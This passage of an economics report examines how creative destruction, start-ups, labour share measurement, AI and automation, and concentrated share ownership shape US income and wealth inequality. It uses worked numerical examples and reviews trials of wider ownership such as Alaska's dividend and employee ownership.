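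Barriers to entry are a problem for Packard and Bylund because such barriers can keep rivals from entering at all. The share of US firms less than a year old fell from 13% in 1980 to about 8%, according to the IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024). *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) finds that since 2000, firms among the four largest in their industry have become less likely to have dropped out of that group four years later. Bessen and colleagues think most of this decline is because the largest firms greatly increased spending on their own software relative to the next tier. Walmart and Amazon, for instance, use such software to manage stock and speed up deliveries, which is hard for a smaller shop to copy. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago attributes at least half of the wider fall in US business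 dynamism to knowledge spreading more slowly between firms.

According to *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020), industry leaders became more likely to lose their position for several decades after 1970. US top incomes were already rising fast in the 1980s and 1990s, so a rise in m explains those years better than a fall in d, which is a poor explanation.

An established firm can also buy a start-up before it becomes a threat. The founder then gets years of expected profit in one payment, and the buyer keeps its customers. Gans warns that creative destruction is "not a given" where this is common. But the prospect of a sale may encourage people to start firms, so banning such purchases could reduce entry. Acquisitions probably do not explain the general fall in displacement, since Bessen and colleagues found that the gap in acquisitions between leaders and second-tier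 firms did not change when it happened.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, are a bigger problem for Packard and Bylund's argument. A better messaging app is little use to someone whose friends all have the old one, so a rival has to win over whole groups at once. This makes the established firm harder to replace, and the firm also grew faster because each new user attracted others. Both effects widen the spread of top incomes. Network effects can fail to protect a firm, as when MySpace's users left for Facebook, but a single new firm may then take over the market, rather than several competitors who push profits down.

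### The missing investors

Gans's main criticism of Jones and Kim, and of Aghion and colleagues, is that they concentrate on who becomes an entrepreneur and seem to neglect capital. Their models give each product or firm one owner. Suppose a start-up sells for $100 million, and the founder owns 20% of it, the staff 15% and outside investors 65%. A model with one owner would give all $100 million to one person. But $65 million goes to the investors, and the effect on inequality depends on whose money they invested. A teachers' pension fund would spread its gain over thousands of people, while a rich family would keep it.

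Investors are also much less exposed to replacement than founders. A founder usually has most of her wealth in one firm, but an investor can own shares in both that firm and the rival that overtakes it, so gains on one may offset losses on the other. Creative destruction can therefore end a founder's high income while having little effect on a fortune spread across the whole stock market.

Jones and Kim concentrated on income from work because it accounts for much of the rise in top incomes in the United States. That share is larger when income from work includes the profits of partnerships and similar firms, but those profits are partly a return on ownership.

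### Inequality as a cause of new firms

Income gaps can in turn affect how many people start firms. A book chapter, *Revisiting the Relationship between Income Equality and Entrepreneurship* (2022), sets out the usual argument that they encourage it, because large rewards tempt able people to take the risk and successful founders build up money to put into further firms. The chapter then draws on research about social trust to question whether the relationship is this simple. Rich savers can also fund other people's ventures, because they can afford to lose the money. Antonelli and colleagues look for an effect of top incomes on new firms in US cities.

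The same savings can leave other businesses with less credit. *Income Inequality and Job Creation* (Doerr, Drechsel and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that high-income households keep relatively more of their savings in stocks and bonds and less in bank deposits. Suppose middle-income households put 50 cents of each dollar they save in the bank and rich households put in 10 cents. If $10 million of saving moves from the first group to the second, banks have $4 million less in deposits to lend. Loans become more expensive for firms that depend on banks, and those firms create fewer jobs than others do.

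Doerr and colleagues found this pattern by comparing US states as their top income shares changed. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the effect is strongest among smaller and new firms. Using a model fitted to these results, they attribute 13% of the fall in small firms' share of employment since 1980 to rising top incomes. A start-up that sells shares to rich investors could thus raise money more easily in an unequal economy, while a new bakery that needs a bank loan finds it harder.

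People without family wealth face a further obstacle if starting a firm takes a minimum amount of money. Sarkar, Rufin and Haughton (2018), in *Inequality and Entrepreneurial Thresholds*, found evidence of such thresholds in a large survey of people across India. The resources needed were a greater hurdle to becoming an employer than to becoming self-employed.

When starting a firm requires a minimum amount of wealth, inequality can either raise or lower the number of new firms. Suppose a firm takes $50,000 to start and nobody can borrow. In a town of 100 people with $30,000 each, no one can start a firm, but if ten of them had $200,000 each and the rest shared what was left, those ten could. In a richer town where everyone has $60,000, all 100 people could start a firm, and concentrating the same total wealth in ten people would cut that number to ten. Outside investors reduce the wealth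 a founder needs, but only for the kinds of firm they want to fund.

Unequal countries tend to have high rates of entrepreneurship, but these rates combine different kinds of business owner. *Entrepreneurship and Inequality* separates people who start a business out of necessity from those who have spotted an opportunity. A street seller who cannot find a job is in the first group and does not threaten established software firms.

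The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Do Trends in Economic Inequality Imply for Innovation and Entrepreneurship?* (2016) favours better education and social insurance, among other measures. Jones and Kim's model offers one reason insurance might help. If people could still get a decent income when their ideas fail, more should be willing to try, and the additional rivals would shorten founders' time at the top.

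### Predictions that data can test

| Claim | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology raised m (Jones and Kim) | Top earners' incomes grew faster after 1980 than before, and faster in the US than in France | Similar growth rates in both periods or both countries |
| Entry lowers top shares (Jones and Kim) | Lower top shares where new firms replace old ones more often | Higher top shares after a rise in entry that has nothing to do with m |
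| Entry raises top shares and mobility (Aghion and colleagues) | More people from poor families reach the top where newcomers innovate | Higher top shares with the same families on top |
| Competition removes founders' gains (*On the relationship between inequality and entrepreneurship*) | The same founders' incomes rise and later fall | Founders stay rich after their firms decline |
| Top incomes starve bank-dependent firms (Doerr and colleagues) | Fewer jobs at these firms, compared with others, after top shares rise | No difference between the two kinds of firm |

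Evidence on US top incomes partly contradicts Jones and Kim's model, in which a rise in m/d increases inequality at every level of the top. Fatih Guvenen and Greg Kaplan, quoted in DeLong's *Should-Read* (2017), found that recent growth in top incomes was concentrated above the 99.99th percentile, a group of about 12,000 households. The income share of people between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles had barely changed in two decades. Much of the growth came through partnerships and similar firms, which makes these models' omission of ownership more serious.

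A correlation between innovation and top incomes across places would not settle the disagreement about how entry affects inequality. Jones and Kim note that information technology could both increase patenting and make founders' incomes grow faster, so patents and top incomes would rise together even if new firms reduced inequality. A useful test has to separate new firms' innovations from those of established firms, and find places where entry became easier for reasons unrelated to the growth of founders' incomes.

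## National statistics and tax records: what has happened to income shares

US workers received 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

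The Commerce Department measures the share differently. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, on the department's measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, including pay, profits, interest and rent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first published the third-quarter total on 25 November, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation that quarter, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, after rising by $384 billion in the second quarter.

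### Why the two official figures differ

The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and the rent that national accounts treat homeowners as paying to themselves. It also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay, assuming that an hour of their work is worth the same as an employee's. The Commerce Department covers the whole economy and counts only what employees receive.

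Suppose businesses outside farming produce $100 billion and pay their employees $48 billion, and the work of their self-employed owners is worth $5 billion. The first method gives a labour share of 53%. Government and charities produce another $20 billion and pay their employees $16 billion. Owner-occupied homes provide $10 billion of housing and employ nobody. For the same economy, the second method gives $64 billion of pay out of $130 billion of output, or 49.2%.

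The Commerce Department's figure is not quite a record low, because *Shares of gross domestic income*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts workers' share at 49.5% in 1929. That also contradicts International Business Times, which expects 2026 to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) more accurately calls 2026 the only such year since 1929.

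Both measures count depreciation, the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, as income. Computers and software wear out or go out of date faster than factory buildings. As firms buy more of this equipment, the labour share can fall without owners getting richer by the same amount.

In 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis also began counting what firms spend on writing their own software as investment instead of a running cost. It did the same for research in 2013. A firm that sells $10 million of services and pays $6 million in wages, including $1 million to programmers who build its internal systems, has a labour share of 60% under the old rule. Under the new rule, the software adds $1 million to its output, and the share falls to 54.5%.

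Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, attribute the entire long-run decline in the US labour share to the national accounts now counting spending on intellectual property products, such as software, as investment. That result depends on an accounting convention that assigns all the income added by this change to the firm's owners. In a start-up, some of that income may belong to the programmers, who often take part of their pay in equity.

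Labor's share of income can fall without pay falling, if profits grow faster than pay. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.2%, while hourly pay and benefits were nearly flat, falling by 0.1% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### How much of the fall could be due to AI

| Period | Employees' pay as a share of US gross domestic income |
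|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2006 | 53.4% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The share has fallen by 8.8 points since 1970, and it had lost 6.7 of those points before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Even if AI had caused all of the decline since then, it would account for only about a quarter of the fall since 1970, or 30% of the fall since 2000.

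The share has recently fallen by about half a point a year, compared with an average of little more than a tenth of a point a year between 1970 and 2022. The speed of the decline doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the share has fallen this fast before. It fell slightly faster between 2001 and 2006, by 3.1 points in total, and then regained more than half of that by 2008. It also fell 2.9 points between 2020 and 2022, after the pandemic had pushed it up. The figure for 2025, the latest year in the annual series, comes from FRED's data after a revision in September 2026, which also lowered the 2024 share from 51.9% to 51.4%. That half-point revision is large compared with the total decline since 2022, which is about two points.

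The labour share equals hourly pay divided by the product of output per hour and the price of that output, so productivity growth provides another check on AI's role. If AI were taking over many tasks, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, which matches the average since 1947 but exceeds the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) considers early effects of AI a possible cause, along with ordinary efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

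Productivity growth explains little of the record low. The share was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, a figure that Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, takes from an earlier official release. It then fell by 0.9 of a point in the second quarter, when hourly pay rose by about 0.6% and output per hour by about 0.35%. Because pay rose faster than productivity, the share could only have fallen this much if the prices of what businesses sold rose by about 2%, well ahead of pay. This doesn't rule out automation as a cause, since a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker can hold wages down without adding much to output, but the effect would be hard to see in these figures.

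AI can also raise profits without replacing workers, because companies that build data centres buy chips and equipment, and the makers of those goods earn more. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. But profits also rose by 590% in fossil fuels and by 292% in the chemical industry, which is largely drug companies. These growth rates make industries that had a poor 2019 look better than they should. Even so, it is hard to attribute the rise in profits mainly to AI when fossil fuel profits grew the most.

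### Rival explanations for the longer decline

Economists disagree about how much of the long-term fall in American workers' share of economic output comes from weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Trade and the growth of very large firms are also plausible causes.

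Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that, in older automation, machines took over tasks faster than new tasks appeared, above all in manufacturing. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) also found that manufacturing mattered, as did the trade sector, which includes shops and wholesalers. But they found little support for the simpler idea that firms replaced workers with machines because machines had become cheaper.

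Their leading candidate was offshoring, or moving work to other countries. Suppose a US company designs and assembles a phone. It adds $500 of value per phone, of which $150 goes to designers, $150 to assembly workers and $200 to profit, so its labour share is 60%. If it instead pays a foreign factory $100 per phone for assembly, it adds $400 of value in the United States, pays its designers $150 and keeps $250, so its labour share falls to 37.5%. National statistics would show much the same change if machines had replaced the assembly workers.

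The labour share can also fall when no firm's own share changes. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used US census records of firms from several industries to show that most of the decline came from sales moving towards firms that already spent little of their income on pay. For example, if ordinary firms spend 70% of their income on pay and a few very large firms spend 40%, the overall share is 64% when the large firms make a fifth of all sales and 55% when they make half. The labour share fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated.

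This explanation matters most for start-ups, because a successful software company is the clearest case of a firm with a low labour share. Its growth would lower the national labour share even if it never automated a job elsewhere. The pattern doesn't show why such firms succeed. They might be more efficient, or they might keep rivals out, as Bessen and colleagues suspect the largest firms do with their private software.

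In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue that firms keep more of what they earn mainly because workers have lost bargaining power, as fewer belong to unions and shareholders press managers harder to hold down costs. They argue that this fits the combination of high profits, low unemployment and low inflation better than a general rise in firms' power over customers does. Elsby and colleagues had found the evidence on unions inconclusive.

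Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital in non-financial companies has been higher since the pandemic than before it. Weak bargaining power among workers would raise returns, and high returns are sometimes cited as evidence of it, but automation also raises returns in the model by Moll and colleagues.

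Elsby and colleagues attributed about a third of the fall in the headline labor share to the way statisticians estimate self-employed people's labor income, which assumes that they earn the same hourly rates as employees.

National series cannot distinguish between these explanations. Offshoring, concentration and software use all grew over the same decades as unions declined, and we cannot observe a United States where one of these changes did not happen. The explanations also overlap. A firm may move work abroad because its union is weak, then use the savings to automate and become very large. Adding up the fractions from different papers would therefore count some of the decline twice.

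### Who gets the income at the top

The labour share does not show which people receive the income, but research on top income shares does. Gómez Carrera (2025), in *World Inequality Report 2026*, describes income as extremely concentrated at the top in every region of the world, and wealth as even more concentrated. Capital's share of global income is rising. Government transfers reduce inequality in every region and account for more of the redistribution than taxes do.

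Researchers have long disagreed about how much top income shares have risen in the United States. Tax returns contain only around 60% of national income. The rest includes employer health insurance, profits that companies keep, and income that people hide from the tax authorities. To estimate shares of all national income, researchers have to make assumptions about who receives the missing part, because no records show this.

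Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2018) found in *Distributional National Accounts* that the top 1% share of US income before tax rose from about 11% in 1980 to about 20% in 2014. Over those years, income per adult in the bottom half stayed at about $16,000 a year, while the national average grew by 60%. Taxes and benefits offset only a small part of the widening gap.

In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Gerald Auten, an economist at the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, estimate that the top 1% received about 14% of pre-tax income in 2019. Their estimate of the rise in that share since 1980 is roughly half that of Piketty and colleagues. They put the share after taxes and benefits at about 9%, little different from the early 1960s. They also find that all income groups gained in real terms.

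| Missing or shared item | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Business income hidden from tax | Follows the business income people report, so much of it goes to the top | Follows the results of random tax audits, so more of it goes to people lower down |
| Public spending such as defence | Mostly in proportion to income | Partly an equal amount per person |
| Families | Count adults and split a couple's income equally | Count everyone and adjust for family size |

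The method used to assign public spending to individuals can greatly change their measured incomes. Suppose a town of 100 people spends $1 million on roads, and one resident has a tenth of all income. She is assigned $100,000 if the spending is divided in proportion to income, but $10,000 if it is divided equally. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but equal division assumes that everyone uses the roads equally, while proportional division leaves inequality as it was before the spending.

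How much business income goes unreported is more of a factual question, but the audits used to measure it miss some of it. If a plumber earns $60,000 and reports $20,000, an audit that follows his bank deposits will probably find the other $40,000. A wealthy owner who routes profits through a chain of partnerships and a foreign account is harder to catch. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared random audits with more targeted enforcement and found that the random ones miss most evasion of this kind. After correcting for this, they estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their income and the bottom half about 7%.

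That supports Piketty and colleagues more on the level of inequality than on the trend. If rich owners hid the same fraction of their income in 1980 as they do now, correcting for it raises the top share in both years. The correction makes the rise since 1980 larger only if hiding has grown. That is plausible, because many more businesses now use partnerships and similar forms, but nobody has comparable evidence for 1980.

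The same growth in partnerships distorts estimates of income shares that rely on tax returns alone. A 1986 tax reform made it cheaper for owners to take profits directly as personal income than to keep them inside a company. Profits that had not been reported on personal returns now appeared there, so top incomes seemed to jump. Both teams correct for this by assigning companies' retained profits to their shareholders, but in different amounts.

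Settling the dispute between the two teams would reveal little about how much start-up founders have made, because both series follow national income and so, like the labour share, leave out the gains founders make when they sell. A start-up worth billions that has yet to make a profit adds only its staff's pay to national income.

### Business owners: pay or profit?

Piketty and colleagues found that the rise in top incomes came from pay until about 2000 and mostly from capital since then. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues, 2019) questions the finding about capital. Much of the income at the top is profit from "pass-through" businesses, which pay no company tax and whose owners report the profits on their own tax returns. An owner who works full-time in such a firm can often lower her taxes by taking profit instead of a salary, so her tax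 return shows as capital income what is partly pay for her work.

Smith and colleagues linked 11 million firms to their owners in tax records. The firms behind top incomes were mostly medium-sized, and their owners were typically of working age and worked in skilled fields such as medicine, law and consulting. To find out how much of the profit depended on the owner, the researchers compared firms whose owners retired, or died before old age, with similar firms whose owners stayed. Profit fell by about three-quarters when the owner left.

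Suppose a dentist owns a practice that makes $400,000 a year. She dies, and her family hires another dentist for $300,000, leaving $100,000. The $300,000 was the value of her work, and the remaining $100,000 is the return on the equipment, premises and name.

Retirement is weaker evidence than death, because an owner may retire when business is already going badly. Early deaths are closer to chance, and the results based on them were similar. But a sudden death can also damage a firm in ways unrelated to the owner's skill, such as a lost contract or a quarrel among heirs. The firm also loses the owner's contacts and reputation along with her work, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of the profit was a reward for effort.

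Counting some pass-through profit as pay raises the share of top incomes that comes from work. Suppose someone receives $200,000 in salary, $600,000 in pass-through profit and $200,000 in dividends. Salary is 20% of her income, but if three-quarters of the profit is really pay, 65% of her income comes from work. On this basis, Smith and colleagues conclude that the typical top earner makes most of her income from her own skills rather than from financial wealth. Their later paper, *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), attributes about a third of the fall in the labour share of US companies since the late 1970s to owners relabelling pay as profit.

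Classifying a dentist's income as pay rather than profit does not change the top income share. But if the income is pay, automation that raises the return on machines does not explain it well.

The result applies to few venture-backed start-ups, however. The most common type of pass-through company cannot have an investment fund as a shareholder, so start-ups that raise venture capital are usually ordinary companies. A founder's gain on a sale also differs from the dentist's income, because the buyer is paying for profits that he expects to continue after the founder has gone. Many buyers insist that the founder stay for a few years, though, which suggests they are not sure the profits would continue without her.

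### Old fortunes and new ones

The top wealth share could rise because the same rich families' wealth grew faster than everyone else's, or because newcomers built bigger fortunes than the people they replaced. Matthieu Gomez (2023) measured these two effects separately in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, using the yearly Forbes 400 lists of the richest Americans from 1983 to 2017.

To illustrate the method, suppose a country has $1,000 million of wealth, and its two richest people own $100 million and $90 million, or 19% of the total. A year later they own $110 million and $95 million, but a third person's wealth has grown from $50 million to $120 million, more than either of theirs. Total wealth has not changed, so the top two now own 23%. Of the four-point rise, 1.5 points come from the growth of the original two fortunes, and 2.5 points come from the newcomer replacing the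 person with $95 million.

Applying this method to the Forbes list, with a further adjustment for deaths and population growth, attributes about half of the rise in the top wealth share to newcomers. This is the most direct national evidence on new firms, because many people reach the list through a company they founded. Models in which existing fortunes only compound, such as the simple version of *Uneven Growth*, therefore leave out about half of the rise.

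Gomez's newcomers include founders, but also people who were already worth hundreds of millions and had an excellent year in property. Forbes also has to estimate the value of private companies, and the 400 people on its list are a tiny part of the top 1%.

The method cannot test Jones and Kim's claim that entry reduces inequality. A newcomer joins the list only by being richer than the person who drops off, so newcomers always add to the measured top share. If a new firm ruins an old one, the loss appears as slower growth of the old owner's fortune, mixed in with all the other causes of slow growth. To measure the damage, researchers would have to know how rich the old owner would have been if the new firm had never started.

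## Who owns the capital: balance sheets and trials of wider ownership

The Forbes list covers only 400 people. The best source on what other American households own is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its staff divide the national total for each kind of asset among groups of households, using proportions from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, they interpolate between surveys and forecast the quarters since the latest one. A change from one quarter to the next may therefore come from the interpolation or forecasting.

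### Shares, private firms and pensions

In the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1% of households held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*. The next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to its series for the 90th to 99th percentiles. The bottom half held 1.1% of the total. For unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships, FRED Trends' *Share of Equity in Noncorporate Business Held by the Top 1%* gives the top 1%'s share, and Voronoi's *Top 1% of U.S. Households Own 53% of Private Business Assets* gives the other groups' shares.

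| Households, ranked by wealth | Shares and mutual funds, third quarter of 2025 | Unincorporated businesses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50.2% | 52.8% |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | 31.6% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The top 0.1% alone held nearly a quarter of the shares and mutual funds, worth $13.3 trillion according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*.

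*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top tenth of families owned 88% of stocks in the second quarter of 2026 and the bottom half owned 0.6%. The Federal Reserve had put the bottom half at 1.1% one quarter earlier. The drop is probably a revision, since these families are unlikely to have sold nearly half their shares in three months. Liverance calculates that counting shares in retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's portion to about 82%. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19.0% of families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000.

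The portion of shares and funds held by the 40% of households just above the middle has fallen the most. It peaked at 21.2% in 2002 and had dropped to 11.6% by early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. It rose during the market slumps of 2000–02, 2008 and 2022, which suggests that concentration partly follows share prices. If so, a long boom would make ownership look more concentrated even if nobody bought or sold anything.

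The top 1% of U.S. households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). But income inequality narrowed slightly between the Federal Reserve's last two surveys. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports that median family income rose by 7% after inflation while the average fell by 6%. The surveys ask about the previous year's income, and investors sold shares at unusually large gains in 2021, so a fall in such gains by 2024 probably explains much of the drop in the average. Many rich families gained wealth that their incomes did not show, as a founder does when her firm rises in value and she doesn't sell it.

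Pension wealth is much more evenly spread. In the first quarter of 2026 the top 1% held 11.8% of the money in defined-contribution plans, where each worker has an account and bears its gains and losses. In defined-benefit plans, where the employer promises a set pension, the top 1% held 6.6%, including 1.6% held by the top 0.1%. Both top 1% figures add the Federal Reserve's shares for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles and the top 0.1%.

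### Why fewer people own start-ups

None of these series reports start-up ownership separately. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* combine shares in unlisted and listed companies, so they don't distinguish a founder's stake from an index fund. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's Gini coefficient of above 0.9 for ownership of listed US shares, and expect start-up ownership to be even more concentrated.

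One or two founders own all of a start-up's shares at first, then exchange some of them for money and work. US law limits who can supply the money, so firms that raise it privately sell mostly to "accredited investors", individuals with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) or more than $1 million of wealth besides their home. Regulators set these limits in the early 1980s and have not raised them for inflation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, estimates that 1.8% of households qualified in 1983 and 18.5% in 2022.

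Qualifying to invest in start-ups does not guarantee access to good deals, because founders choose their investors and many venture funds accept only large sums. Since 2016 anyone has been able to buy start-up shares on crowdfunding sites, but a firm can raise no more than $5 million a year that way.

When a company lists its shares also affects who gains from its growth. More companies now stay private for longer because private funds can supply the money they need, according to Business Report's *How business ownership is once again becoming a family affair*. Amazon listed in 1997, three years after its founding, at a value of less than half a billion dollars, so ordinary investors could buy in for almost all of its later growth. Facebook listed in 2012 at about $104 billion, and the value created up to that point went to founders, staff and private investors.

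Wider access would not necessarily have made ordinary savers richer. Bricker, Moore and Volz (2025), in *Rates of return on private and public businesses*, found that listed firms have generally earned higher returns than private ones over the past 30 years, except in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. The private firms they studied include every kind of family business, so the result is weak evidence about start-ups. But an outsider who bought start-up shares at random would mostly own shares in firms that fail.

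### The owners behind the funds

Households and non-profit organisations held $67.8 trillion of shares at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). They held $20.6 trillion of that indirectly, including $8.1 trillion through private pension funds. Venture funds also get much of their money from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers, as well as from rich families.

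The start-up that sold for $100 million gave 20% of the proceeds to the founder, 15% to the staff and 65% to a venture fund. If the fund paid $15 million for its stake, its profit is $50 million. The fund's managers typically keep a fifth of the profit, here $10 million. The founder, the staff and a handful of managers therefore receive $45 million, and the institutions and families that supplied the fund's money receive the remaining $55 million.

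If a public pension fund supplied two-fifths of that money, it receives $22 million. Its members do not get larger pensions, because the employer has promised them a set amount. The gain goes mostly to taxpayers, because the employer can pay less into the plan. Members of a defined-contribution plan would gain directly, but such plans have rarely invested in venture funds.

A university spends its endowment income on scholarships, salaries and research, so the gain reaches students and staff, but the students often come from rich families. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Mobility Report Cards*, linked college records to tax returns and found 38 American colleges with more students from the top 1% of families by income than from the bottom 60%. Many of the best-endowed universities are among them.

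### Shares as pay

Staff who receive shares are both workers and owners. In *Human Capitalists* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan count the shares that firms give skilled workers as labour income. Suppose a software firm produces $10 million of output. It pays its engineers $3 million in cash and its other staff $2 million, and gives the engineers shares worth $1 million. If only cash counts as pay, the labour share is 50%, of which the engineers get 30 points. Counting the shares as pay raises the labour share to 60% and the engineers' part of it to 40 points.

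Eisfeldt and colleagues estimated the yearly value of equity pay from the shares that US firms set aside for staff. In manufacturing, equity made up more than a third of skilled workers' total pay in recent years. Counting it removes a large part of the measured fall in the labour share since the 1980s and turns the fall in skilled workers' share into a slight rise.

This is the right way to measure what firms pay for skill, since the engineers got the shares for working. But if $100,000 of shares then grows to $1 million, the engineer has earned $100,000 from work and $900,000 from ownership. US tax records may show the whole million as wages or none of it, depending on the type of grant. As with the dentist's profit, relabelling the income does not narrow the gaps between people. The labour share can therefore hold steady while pay shifts from workers without shares to workers who have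 them.

### If automation moves 5% of income to profits

Suppose a country of 100 households, each with the same number of adults, has a national income of $10 million, of which 80% is wages and 20% is profits. The richest household owns 50% of shares and earns 8% of wages, the next nine own 37% and earn 25%, the next forty own 12% and earn 45%, and the bottom fifty own 1% and earn 22%. The ownership figures are roughly those of the United States. Automation then moves 5% of national income, or $500,000, from wages to profits, cutting everyone's wages by the same proportion.

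| Each household in the group | Shares held as now: before | After | Equal stakes: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest household | $1,640,000 | $1,850,000 | $660,000 | $625,000 |
| Next nine | $304,400 | $311,100 | $242,200 | $233,300 |
| Next forty | $96,000 | $91,900 | $110,000 | $109,400 |
| Bottom fifty | $35,600 | $33,500 | $55,200 | $58,000 |

With shares held as they are now, the richest household gains 13% and each of the bottom fifty loses 6%. With equal stakes, the same automation narrows the gap, as the richest household loses 5% and the bottom fifty gain 5%. A group breaks even when it owns the same percentage of shares as it earns of wages. The bottom half earns 22% of wages here but owns only 1% of the shares, so its shares offset almost none of its wage losses.

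Most of the difference between the two halves of the table comes from sharing out the existing capital, which would cost the richest household nearly $1 million a year before any automation. A milder version would put only the extra $500,000 into a common fund and pay it out equally. Each of the bottom fifty households would then have $38,400, more than before automation, and the richest would have $1,605,000. The example holds national income fixed. If automation instead raised everyone's income in proportion, 6.3% growth would make up the bottom half's losses under present ownership.

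### Trials of wider ownership

Alaska comes closest to the common fund. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of its oil revenue. The payment was $1,000 in 2025. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before the dividend began. Jones and Marinescu found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman (2018) found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans, though the effect shrank over time.

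These are good results for a modest payment, but they cannot show what a dividend large enough to live on would do. Alaskans also have no shares to sell, and politicians can change the dividend, which the governor roughly halved in 2016.

In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a tradable voucher to exchange for shares in state firms. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, or handed them to investment funds that collapsed, and ownership soon became highly concentrated. Russia was in economic crisis and had weak courts, so a more stable country might have better results. Even there, ownership would stay equal only if poorer owners could afford to keep their shares.

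Employee ownership gives workers a stake in their firm. In the US, a trust usually holds the shares for workers until they leave. Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) pooled 102 samples covering about 57,000 firms and found a very small positive correlation (0.04) between employee ownership and performance. Well-run firms may be more likely to adopt employee ownership, so even this small correlation may overstate its effect. In *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014), Han Kim and Paige Ouimet followed US firms before and after they set up such plans. Productivity and pay both rose when the plan held less than 5% of the shares and the firm was not too large. Bigger plans had smaller effects on average, partly because some firms used them to replace wages or fend off a takeover.

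Workers who hold their employer's shares also risk losing their jobs and their savings together. When the energy company Enron failed in 2001, its shares made up about 60% of the assets in its staff's retirement plan. An equal stake in every firm avoids this, because one firm's failure barely changes the value of the stake. But such a stake gives a worker no particular reason to help her own employer do well.

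Child accounts start earlier in life. In 2007, researchers in Oklahoma randomly chose about half of some 2,700 newborns and put $1,000 in a college savings account for each. By age four, children from poorer families with these accounts had somewhat better social and emotional development than those without, and their mothers had fewer symptoms of depression. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about early childhood, but not about adult wealth. In Britain, the government opened investment accounts for children born between 2002 and 2011. By 2024, more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed theirs, and the unclaimed accounts held an average of about £2,200.

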